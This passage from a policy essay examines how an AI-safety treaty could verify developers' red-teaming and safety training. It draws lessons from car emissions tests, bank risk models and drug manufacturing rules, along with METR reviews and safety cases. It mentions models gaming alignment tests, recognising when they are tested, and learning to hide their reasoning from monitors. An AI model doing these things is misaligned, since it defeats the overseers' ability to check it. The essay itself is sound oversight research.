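Honest errors are a bigger problem. If a genuine record fails the check 1% of the time, a sample of 149 has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, while a cheat would benefit if both sides routinely dismissed failures as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice. Inspectors might first repeat the check, then examine neighbouring records and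 interview the engineers last.

Retention periods should depend on the size of the record. Transcripts, safety examples and test logs take little space, so developers could keep them for five years, along with the weights from before and after safety training. Intermediate weights are much larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that saving a model with 405 billion weights at each of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. Under the scheme Nguyen and colleagues tested, the trainer keeps the segments the verifier has drawn and deletes the rest, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. This scheme requires the verifier to draw the segments promptly.

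### What genuine records can miss

A company can train its model further after the test, which changes the fingerprint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that they lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A treaty certificate could likewise apply to one set of fingerprints and expire when any of them changes. Inspectors would still need access to versions that only the company's own staff use, because customers don't see the replies from those versions.

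Inspectors also can't learn about an undeclared model from the records of a declared one, which is the completeness problem described at the start. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that developers list all the hardware in each data centre, much as nuclear sites submit inventories. Inspectors could then compare the list with other sources, as the IAEA does. Krawec considers this hard to achieve soon because no international body has the power to demand such lists. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show that a data centre is only running finished models, based on a difference between how that work and training are organised. For now, whistleblowers and interviews may be more useful. Baker and colleagues consider them among the easiest measures for states to introduce,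 although their effectiveness depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal those people are.

Finally, the work can be worthless even if every record is genuine. Testers might, for instance, spend 500 hours rewording a single request. The time sheets would be accurate, the fingerprints would match, and a re-run would reproduce every reply. An inspector would discover the problem only by reading the transcripts, and could report a violation only if the agreement specified how varied the attacks had to be.

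## How exact tests are gamed and loose standards are stretched

A developer can satisfy an exact rule with worthless work, such as those 500 hours of rewording, and a government can interpret a loose standard to suit its own companies. Regulators have used an exact test for car emissions and a loose standard for bank capital long enough to measure how each can fail.

### A fixed test for cars

Until 2017, carmakers in the European Union measured a new model's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions with the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that the car follows on rollers in a laboratory. From 2009, the EU defined manufacturers' CO2 targets by the results of this test.

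The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official values with the fuel drivers actually used. ICCT (2015) puts the gap at 8% for cars built in 2001 and 40% for those built in 2014. A car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre therefore emitted about 108 grams on the road if built in 2001 and 140 if built in 2014. One cause was how manufacturers calculated the air and tyre resistance that the rollers simulated, since a lower value makes the test easier. *From laboratory to road* (2014), an earlier report in the same series, attributes the low results to "permitted flexibilities" and notes that the cycle was not designed to measure average fuel consumption.

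Some manufacturers also cheated. A scandal broke in 2015 over software designed to defeat the tests (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). Volkswagen's software detected laboratory test conditions and fully ran the nitrogen oxide controls only during those tests.

The EU began phasing in a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) compared official figures with the fuel logs of about 162,600 cars in Germany. For cars built in 2018, the gap between the two was 32.7% under the old test and 7.7% under the new one. By 2022, the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1%.

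The EU also introduced tests for nitrogen oxides and particles on public roads, using portable equipment. A manufacturer can't arrange the traffic or the weather, so these tests are harder to game. They are less exact, though, and the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The CO2 targets still depend on laboratory tests.

Between 2009 and 2022, official CO2 emissions in the German data fell by 19.5%, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8%, less than a third as much. Researchers could measure this gap only because every car had an official figure from the same test, which they could compare with the fuel logs. If the law had merely required "reasonably clean" cars, there would have been no such figure.

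### Tuning to public AI tests

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This version ranked second, but Meta had tuned it for conversation. When the version Meta released for download was later ranked, it placed far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release.

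Testing many variants and publishing the best score raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard errors above their true level by chance. Comparing fingerprints would have revealed the switch of models, but not the selection among variants.

Tuning to safety tests is harder to establish than tuning to LMArena, which measures popularity. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Researchers could check the car test against fuel consumption, but there is no equivalent measurement of a model's aims. For refusals, the nearest equivalent is how the model responds to real users.

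### Banks that calculate their own risk

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The basic international minimum is 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier holdings count for more. Regulators let many large banks calculate the risk with their own models, subject to approval. These models can be more accurate than a fixed table because each bank knows its own portfolio. But using them also gives banks a reason to underestimate risk, since a model that halves the risk-weighted total halves the required capital.

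To find out how much banks' models differed, the Basel Committee (2013), which sets international banking standards, had 15 internationally active banks assess the same hypothetical trading portfolio. For the most diversified set of positions, the highest capital requirement was more than twice the lowest. In a second phase, the Committee broadly confirmed these findings and found that results usually varied more for complex positions. This is discouraging for AI, because inspectors would most need judgment when assessing the newest and least familiar models.

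The Committee cautions that hypothetical portfolios show only potential, not actual, variation. Different answers also don't prove cheating, because two honest modellers can make different assumptions about a rare event.

Regular comparison seems to help. The European Banking Authority now runs such exercises every year, which lets national supervisors identify "undue variability" and question the banks responsible. In June 2026 the EBA (2026) reported "stable and relatively low dispersion" for market risk, which it attributed to better data and more similar modelling. But if every bank overlooks the same risk, their results will still be similar and all of them will hold too little capital.

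### When an expert accepts the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on its models uses eight claims to build its case about misalignment. One is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An inspector cannot check either phrase by counting anything.

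METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

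These findings would produce different verdicts under treaty clauses that sound much alike.

| Wording of the clause | Verdict on METR's findings |
|---|---|
| The risk must be low | Compliant, on the reviewers' best guess |
| The developer must demonstrate that the risk is low | Non-compliant |
| An outside expert must review the developer's risk report and publish the findings | Compliant, whatever the expert found |

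An earlier review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* from May 2026, shows how much can depend on small choices that no rule covers. It examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

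Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. A regulator deciding before release would not have had the evidence from public use.

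Even a written threshold can leave room for interpretation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Which failure matters more in a treaty

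Opponents of exact rules can argue that the carmakers did what any company would do. If an agreement requires 500 hours of red-teaming, a developer has little reason to pay for more, and will look for the cheapest way to fill those hours. Supporters can reply that the rule at least lets a rival prove a breach, since Beijing and Washington can agree that 470 hours is less than 500. Even a gamed rule may achieve something. Road emissions fell by 5.8%, though some of that drop might have happened anyway.

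Reviewers who use judgment can apply a rule's purpose to situations its drafters did not foresee. Nobody writing a treaty would have thought to ban a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%", but METR's reviewers saw the problem when they read the questions. But reviewers from rival states may not see the same problems. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain. The two organisations were cooperating, and neither had much to gain from a quarrel. If a Chinese panel declared the risk unacceptable on the same evidence, the American government would suspect it of trying to delay a competitor.

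Bank supervisors can order a bank with an outlying model to change it or hold more capital. Nobody would have that power under an agreement between the United States and China, so conflicting judgments could persist indefinitely. Gaming an exact test does damage more slowly, and other states can measure it if they collect the right data. The agreement should therefore define violations with exact rules and leave judgment for deciding what inspectors look at next and which rules need tightening.

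### An exact floor with a general duty above it

European emissions law already combined the two. Regulation 715/2007 required the fixed test and also banned defeat devices, except those needed to protect the engine from damage. Choosing a favourable value for road resistance could therefore be legal, but using software that detected the test was not. Manufacturers stretched the exception by arguing that it covered ordinary wear and clogging, and the EU's Court of Justice did not reject that argument until December 2020.

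A treaty without such a court should set different consequences for the two parts. If a developer falls short of the 500 hours, the other states could impose the agreed penalty. If they suspect a breach of the general duty to test seriously, the developer might have 30 days to explain itself in writing and open specified records. The governments would then hold talks. The dispute could still end without a verdict, but the inspectors would have learned something. The treaty should also state that meeting the 500-hour minimum does not prove compliance with the general duty, or companies will treat it as the most that can be required of them.

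### Unannounced variants of a known test

Inspectors can compare a model's scores on published questions and on unseen variants, much as with the secret part of a suite, but they have to allow for chance. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 500 published dangerous requests but only 88% of 500 new variants. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 1.75 percentage points,

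so the gap of seven points is four standard errors, far too large to be luck. A gap of two points could easily be chance. The agreement might set a limit of five points, which a model with a true rate of 95% on both sets would almost never exceed.

The new variants might be harder, so inspectors should first try both sets on a reference model that nobody has tuned to either. A developer could also train on thousands of its own variants. If those were diverse enough, the model might learn to refuse the whole class of requests, which is the behaviour the test is meant to check for. Variants help less against a model that recognises when it is being tested, since it may recognise the new version too.

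The EU now also checks its car test against fuel consumption data that new cars record on the road. The European Commission uses the data to calculate the gap between consumption on the road and in the laboratory, according to the European Environment Agency (EEA). Dornoff and colleagues propose using the same data to correct manufacturers' official results if the gap grows. They believe this could start in 2027, whereas regulators plan to start in 2030.

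An AI agreement could similarly compare a model's refusal rate in the test with its refusal rate on a random sample of real dangerous requests, examined at the neutral site. Some gap is normal because real requests differ from test questions, so the agreement should limit how much the gap grows. Users' privacy would be the main obstacle. Companies could first remove names and other identifying details, but inspectors would then have to trust that the companies had removed nothing else.

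### Expert panels that publish their reasons

States could appoint a panel to judge questions that no test settles, and require it to explain its judgments. METR's May review offers a useful format. For each major claim, METR separately graded the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim. It also classified each objection as minor, significant or critical. A panel using this format could agree that a model is probably safe while finding that its developer had not shown this.

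Published reasons are only as convincing as the evidence published with them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. In November's assessment of research acceleration, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are competent. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish redacted reports while boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full text. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under a treaty, panel members from both countries would have to see the full evidence, and neither country's companies would welcome that.

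Governments could use the bank regulators' method to test beforehand how much such panels would agree. An American panel and a Chinese panel would each assess the same 20 invented case files, then compare their verdicts and reasons. Panels that each passed half the files at random would agree on about ten, so if the real panels agreed on only 11, negotiators should move more of the requirement into the exact floor. Even if they agreed on 18, that would be an optimistic estimate, because their verdicts could still diverge once a real company was involved.

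## Allowing for different and secret training methods

An exact minimum applies the same numbers to every developer, but leading developers do not all use the same methods to make their models safe. A requirement based on one company's method could be easy for that company to meet and nearly impossible for another. Developers also keep much of their training secret, so a verifier may have to judge a method without seeing all of it.

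### How developers' methods differ

GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five practices: filtering pre-training data, safety training after pre-training, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and testing before release. Developers rely on them to different degrees.

Anthropic relies heavily on written principles and on classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous content. Its constitution for Claude includes hard constraints, which the model must follow even if it considers them unethical. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise that rule. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners that defend critical software can use. Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. On tasks that trigger its classifiers,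 Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8.

The biology classifier has its own constitution, which describes harmful and permitted content. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company revised the constitution after the launch, used it to write new training data and retrained the classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests.

OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which means helping as far as is safe instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers "Alignment Values Training" and monitorability (how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, for example from the model's written reasoning). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes further protections around the model: sealed test environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards that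 block misuse by the public.

Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on such filters once people download the weights. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model describes training a grader on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe, and using the grader in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also screens conversations on its own service for risky content, but people who download R1 get the safety training without the screening. OpenAI took the further precaution of filtering hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models released in August 2025.

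### Who would lose under a single recipe

If a treaty required 10,000 training examples of refusals, OpenAI would have to add training that works against safe completions, while a developer that already trains on refusals would not have to change anything. If the treaty required classifiers instead, Anthropic would comply immediately, but DeepSeek could not make people who download its models run them. Mandatory filtering of pre-training data would suit open-weight developers better, though it could make a model less useful to vaccine researchers.

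A rule can also favour a method through the way it measures safety. China's standard, for example, tests a model without its filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably get the same score on such a test, even though Anthropic considers only Fable 5 suitable for the public. Testing the whole service would instead favour filters, because a developer could get a good score with strong filters and then publish the weights without them.

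Requiring every developer to use the same training method might even do harm. For example, if every developer had to train its model's written reasoning to look safe, models might learn to hide the thoughts that OpenAI's monitors look for.

### Four designs

An agreement could allow for these differences in four ways.

| Design | What the developer submits | How the verifier decides | Main weak point |
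|---|---|---|---|
| Common core | Records of a few steps that every developer must take | Checks each step against the text | Leaves out any step that one major developer cannot take |
| Menu | Its choice from a list of accepted methods, with records | Confirms that the method is on the list and that the developer used it | Developers choose the cheapest method |
| Equivalence shown by test | Test results for its own method and for a reference | Compares the results, allowing a stated margin | The test may miss the danger |
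| Approved plan | A plan, with an argument that following it is safe enough | An international body approves the plan, and inspectors check the work against it | Approval requires judgment |

A common core could consist of steps that do not depend on the training method, such as fingerprinting the weights, keeping red-teaming transcripts and testing the release version against listed risks. The core could also include the low minimum of 2,000 examples suggested earlier, if safe completions counted as well as refusals. Data filtering and classifiers would have to be left out, even though they may provide most of a particular model's protection.

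The European Commission's Code of Practice comes close to giving developers a list of methods to choose from. It has eight examples of safety measures, including filtering training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to the model in stages. Because the last example is "other emerging safety mitigations", an inspector could not reject a method for being absent from the list. A treaty would need a closed list with a minimum amount for each method. Without the minimum, a developer could remove ten documents from its pre-training data and claim to have filtered it.

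### Showing that another method is as good

Equivalence means accepting a different procedure because someone has shown that it does at least as well as the prescribed one. The agreement must specify who has to show this, what measure they must use, and how much worse the substitute may score and still be accepted.

Whether a substitute training method is accepted can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model trained with the prescribed method and one trained with the substitute are each tested on 1,000 dangerous requests, and they give harmful answers to 5% and 6% of them, respectively. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point. If the verifier must prove that the substitute is worse, the substitute is accepted, because a one-point gap could easily be chance. If the developer must instead prove with 95% confidence that the substitute is no more than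 two points worse, it is rejected, because the true gap could be as large as 2.7 points.

The developer should bear the burden of proof, since it chose the substitute and can pay for a larger test. European law already takes a similar approach. According to CSET, regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the AI Act, while other companies must prove it by other means.

A smaller margin requires a much larger test. If two methods are equally good and both have a failure rate of p, the number of requests needed for each model is roughly

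n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²,

where δ is the permitted margin. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and a 90% chance that the developer succeeds in proving its case. With a failure rate of 5%, a margin of two points requires about 2,000 requests for each model, and a margin of one point about 8,100. Putting the same requests to both models would usually reduce these numbers.

Small margins can also add up. If each new method's failure rate can be up to one percentage point higher than that of the last accepted method, five replacements could raise the rate from 5% to 10%. The agreement should therefore require every substitute to be compared with the original reference.

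Testers should have the same access to a model that an attacker would have. For a closed model, they should attack the whole service with its classifiers running. For an open-weight model, they should attack the bare weights and be allowed some fine-tuning, perhaps 1,000 chip-hours. Testing both models under the same conditions would give a misleading attack success rate for at least one of them. Even tests under the right conditions would not reveal a model's hidden aims, so equivalent test results are better evidence of equivalent refusals and jailbreak resistance than of equivalent alignment.

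### The European test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code of Practice already lets developers rely on a comparison between models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it needs to do little more for those models.

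The comparison starts with a "safe reference model". This model must have gone through the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then counts as similarly safe with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
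- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer makes this judgment itself. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. Meanwhile, the public may be using a model whose exemption no longer has a basis.

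The Code does not define "negligible". Suppose Opus answers 60% of 400 biology questions correctly and Sonnet answers 62%. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a developer and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether two points is negligible. The Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which might mean that Sonnet should score several points below Opus. A treaty would need to replace both phrases with one number.

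The benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is little evidence of how well its safeguards work. The third condition covers safeguards, but only known differences, and a company that never tested how easily Haiku could be jailbroken might know of none. The test is sensible for sister models with the same safeguards, as in the Opus example, but it would be a poor way to compare Anthropic's classifiers with DeepSeek's safety training.

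The choice of reference model would also cause problems between states. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, and about other models if they have the weights and all the information needed for a full assessment. Companies rarely have such access to a competitor's closed model, so most would use their own. A careless developer could then prove only that its new model was as safe as its old one, which may itself be unsafe. An international agreement should use a common reference, such as an open-weight model that laboratories in both countries have tested.

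### Approving a plan and checking it

Europe and California already require developers to write plans, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules in one document. In Europe, the developer sends the unredacted plan to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Neither Europe nor California makes the developer wait for the plan to be approved. An international agreement could require approval, and the developer would support its application with a safety case.

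A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six British industries use the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument concerns deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For example, the objective might be that a model gives a novice no serious help in making a nerve agent. The argument might be that the model lacks the knowledge, and the evidence would be capability tests by chemists. The scope might cover the public service but exclude customers who can fine-tune the model.

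This format accommodates different methods because developers can argue for safety in different ways. Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI lists four kinds of argument. Filtering the pre-training data would support the argument that the model cannot cause a catastrophe (inability). Classifiers would support the argument that measures around the model prevent a catastrophe (control). Training on principles would support the argument that the model would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness). In the fourth kind, deference, AI advisers already considered trustworthy vouch for the system.

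Scher and Thiergart also outline a verification process. The developer presents a plan stating the model's architecture, the training data, the tests to run during training, the classifiers and the permitted uses. An international body approves or rejects the plan. Verifiers then check the work through the re-runs, secure hardware and inspections described earlier. A tamper-proof log would help show that the developer ran the experiments cited in its case.

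Verifiers must keep checking arguments from control for as long as the model is in use, because the protection ends if someone switches off the classifiers. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few secure data centres and confirming there that the classifiers run. This cannot work for open-weight models, so their developers would need a different argument. Verifiers must also look for models developed outside any approved plan, which is again the problem of completeness.

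A developer might depart from an approved plan to save money or to enter a new market. For example, if its safety case covers only the use of a model for AI research, it is not allowed to use the model to run a pharmaceutical company. Inspectors can detect unapproved uses fairly easily if the plan lists the permitted ones.

Deciding whether the plan was good enough is harder. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers could probably establish that a developer followed its safety case, if the necessary technology were developed, but someone would still have to make sure the case was good. They also say the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough to discuss this goal easily, and they mostly analyse limits on training computation instead.

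OpenAI has begun to use similar documents internally. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. A different member of staff looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims.

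An international body could borrow the dissent report and have experts from another state write it. The veto would be riskier to copy, since a government could use it to delay a rival's model. A safer rule would set a deadline for the decision and require any rejection to identify the claim that lacked evidence. The body should also reject plans that promise only "appropriate" testing, which inspectors could not check. Developers will want to change their plans after approval, as drug makers do with approved production processes, so the agreement must specify which changes need a new decision.

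### What a verifier needs to know about a secret recipe

Anthropic has indicated which knowledge it considers most useful to competitors. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it limits Fable 5's help with building frontier models, with pre-training pipelines, training spread over many machines, and chip design as examples. A passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says Anthropic worries about speeding up developers who may lack "commensurate safeguards". None of the three examples is a safety method, so a verifier could learn a good deal about safety training without learning what Anthropic guards most closely.

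Some safety records are still sensitive. Red-teaming transcripts and saved reinforcement-learning attempts can contain thousands of exact reasoning traces, which others could use to train their own models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting such traces as a matter of cybersecurity and national security.

| Part of the recipe | Value to a rival | What the verifier needs to learn |
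|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Low, especially if already public | The full text |
| Safety examples | Moderate; some may contain dangerous information | Number for each risk, and a sample to read |
| Reasoning traces and graded attempts | High, because a rival could train on them | Whether they match the declared training |
| Classifier rules and thresholds | High for an attacker trying to stay just below them | Whether the classifier is running, and how much it blocks |
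| Pre-training data and filters | High, both commercially and for military models | Whether listed dangerous material is absent |
| Training code and hardware set-up | Very high | Whether a re-run gives the declared result |

For most rows, the verifier needs only a count, a comparison or a small sample, which the neutral site described earlier could provide. Disclosing the full training recipe would give a rival much more than verification requires. If a company needed six months and twenty failed experiments to find a training method, a competitor who read the method could skip those experiments. Even safety techniques have military value, because a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful to an army. The leading country would lose the most from full disclosure, while a developer that already publishes its weights and methods would lose little.

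Sharing some safety techniques could benefit both sides, since each is at risk from the other's models. For example, governments could publish methods for preventing jailbreaks while keeping the pre-training recipe secret. They would have to decide case by case what to publish, because details of a classifier may help attackers as well as other developers.

Ordinary auditing offers only partial protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A company can sue an auditor who breaks such an agreement, but it would have little legal recourse against a Chinese or American intelligence agency. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Rival states would want that level, but the top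 two are not yet feasible. An early agreement would therefore have to require more disclosure than companies want or leave governments less certain than they would like.

### The objection that approved plans are unequal

Critics could object that approved plans hold states to unequal standards. Suppose the international body lets an American company use 500 safety examples because the company has strong classifiers, but requires 5,000 from a Chinese company that publishes its weights. China's government would see a rule ten times as strict for its own developer, and could not easily check whether the classifiers justified the difference, because their details would be secret.

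Supporters of approved plans can reply that requiring identical steps also treats companies unequally, since a rule requiring classifiers would place no new burden on Anthropic but could exclude DeepSeek altogether. They can argue that the body should instead accept the same level of risk from each company. Both companies could face the same objective, such as a 5% limit on the success rate of attacks against the version that attackers can obtain, and meet it by different means.

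This reply is convincing for misuse, where testers can measure whether the two companies have reached the same result. It is weaker for hidden aims, where the body would have to compare two arguments without a common measurement. For those risks, the agreement should make more steps mandatory for all developers, even if the steps suit some of them badly.

The body could also publish a short reason for every concession and offer the same terms to all developers. If it accepted a classifier with a stated blocking rate in place of 4,500 examples, any company that demonstrated the same rate could make the same substitution. A government that suspected favouritism could then cite a specific precedent.

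## How rules for making medicines were harmonised

Drug regulators approve each company's own production process and then check whether the factory follows it. An international body might do much the same with AI developers' plans. Over more than fifty years, drug regulators have made their rules so similar that some governments now rely on each other's inspectors. Drug regulation is in one way a closer precedent than controls on plutonium or nerve gas, because drug inspectors mostly check whether a legitimate company did careful work and kept honest records.

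### What the rules require of a factory

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules on how companies must produce, record and check medicines. It exists because testing the finished product is not enough. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If all 100 are good, the 3/n bound used earlier for failed attacks still allows nearly 3% of the batch, or about 59,000 tablets, to be bad. The manufacturer cannot test every tablet because testing destroys them, so regulators control how it makes them.

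The American regulations, eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), require a company to write a master record of the ingredients, weights, steps and expected yield, which one person signs and a second person checks. For each batch, workers fill in a copy as they go, noting the dates, machines and weights, and who carried out and checked each significant step. If the yield falls outside the stated limits and nobody can explain why, the company must investigate that batch and any others that might have the same fault.

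Before release, a quality control unit reviews the whole record and can reject the batch. In the European Union, a named "qualified person" must certify the batch. The company stores a reserve sample, usually twice the amount needed for the required tests. It keeps the batch records for at least a year after the medicine expires, and inspectors may copy them.

A company must also validate important processes, which means showing in advance that they work reliably. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes how this works for sterile injections. To test the room, the procedure and the people together, staff do a full production run with a growth medium in place of the drug. If microbes later grow in the vials, the run has failed, even if the room and the equipment each passed separate tests.

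Much of the wording is loose. Equipment must be "of appropriate design, adequate size, and suitably located". Another section reads, in full, "Adequate lighting shall be provided in all areas", and two inspectors might well disagree about whether lighting is adequate. A few items are exact enough that they would agree. For instance, a manufacturer that has to use a fibre-releasing filter for an injectable drug must add a second filter, normally with pores no larger than 0.2 micron.

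The rules are still fairly easy to inspect because they repeatedly require the company to write its own procedure and follow it. Even an inspector with no firm opinion on how often a mixing tank needs cleaning can compare the cleaning log with the company's schedule. This is the management-based regulation described earlier for meat plants, with a regulator who can object if the schedule is too lax.

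The American rules are officially known as *current* good manufacturing practice. FDA explains that the word "current" requires companies to use up-to-date technology and systems, so equipment that was excellent 10 or 20 years ago may no longer be adequate. The standard companies must meet can therefore rise each decade without anyone amending the 1978 text, and the phrase "state of the art" in the European Code of Practice can have the same effect. FDA can ask a court to seize a company's drugs or order the company to stop breaking the rules.

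American law treats a drug as "adulterated" if its maker breaks the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that it is harmful. An AI agreement would need the same principle, because an inspector could show that a developer skipped half of the required red-teaming but could rarely show that this made the model dangerous.

### Fifty years of harmonisation

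The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote the first international good manufacturing practice (GMP) text in the late 1960s. In 1970 ten European countries signed the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, under which they recognised each other's factory inspections. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which later wrote shared guidelines on more technical matters.

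| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's first GMP text | Requested in 1967, endorsed in 1969 | 2 years |
| Replacement of the Convention by a looser scheme, PIC/S | 1970 to 1995 | 25 years |
| FDA's entry into PIC/S | Applied in 2005, joined in 2011 | Over 5 years |
| ICH Q7, on making active ingredients | 1998 to 2000 | Under 3 years |
| ICH Q8 to Q11, on development, risk and quality systems | 2003 to 2012 | 9 years |
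| ICH Q12, on changes after approval | Adopted in November 2019 | Over 5 years |
| EU–US recognition of inspections | Signed in 1998, complete for human medicines in all EU states in 2019 | 21 years |

Agreeing on a text was easiest when a good draft already existed. According to PIC/S, its GMP guide grew out of WHO's and is practically identical to the EU guide of 1989. PIC/S also helped write the first draft of what became Q7, so the inspectors who would have to apply that guideline had already worked out much of its content.

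Q12 took longer, more than five years according to ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers. National adoption then added more time. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted the guideline in January 2020 (EMA, *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle*, 2020). FDA (2021) published it as final guidance in May 2021, eighteen months after the international text was ready.

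The original Convention was a treaty between states, and under EU law its EU members could no longer admit new countries on their own. In 1995 the inspection agencies got round this by setting up the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an informal arrangement between authorities that doesn't oblige any member to accept another's inspections. More than 50 authorities now belong to it, probably in part because joining commits them to so little. A new member must still show that its inspectorate meets the scheme's standards, which is why the FDA's application took over five years.

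Building trust between inspectorates took much longer than writing the rules. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections after a three-year transition, but that period ended without recognition. In 2012 Congress gave FDA clear authority to rely on foreign inspectors. From 2014 FDA staff observed European officials' audits of each other's inspectorates, so they could see how the inspectorates worked as well as read their rules. FDA also assessed every EU country separately. When the revised agreement took effect in November 2017, FDA had recognised only 8 of the 28, although all of them had been applying the same EU guide. FDA recognised the last in July 2019.

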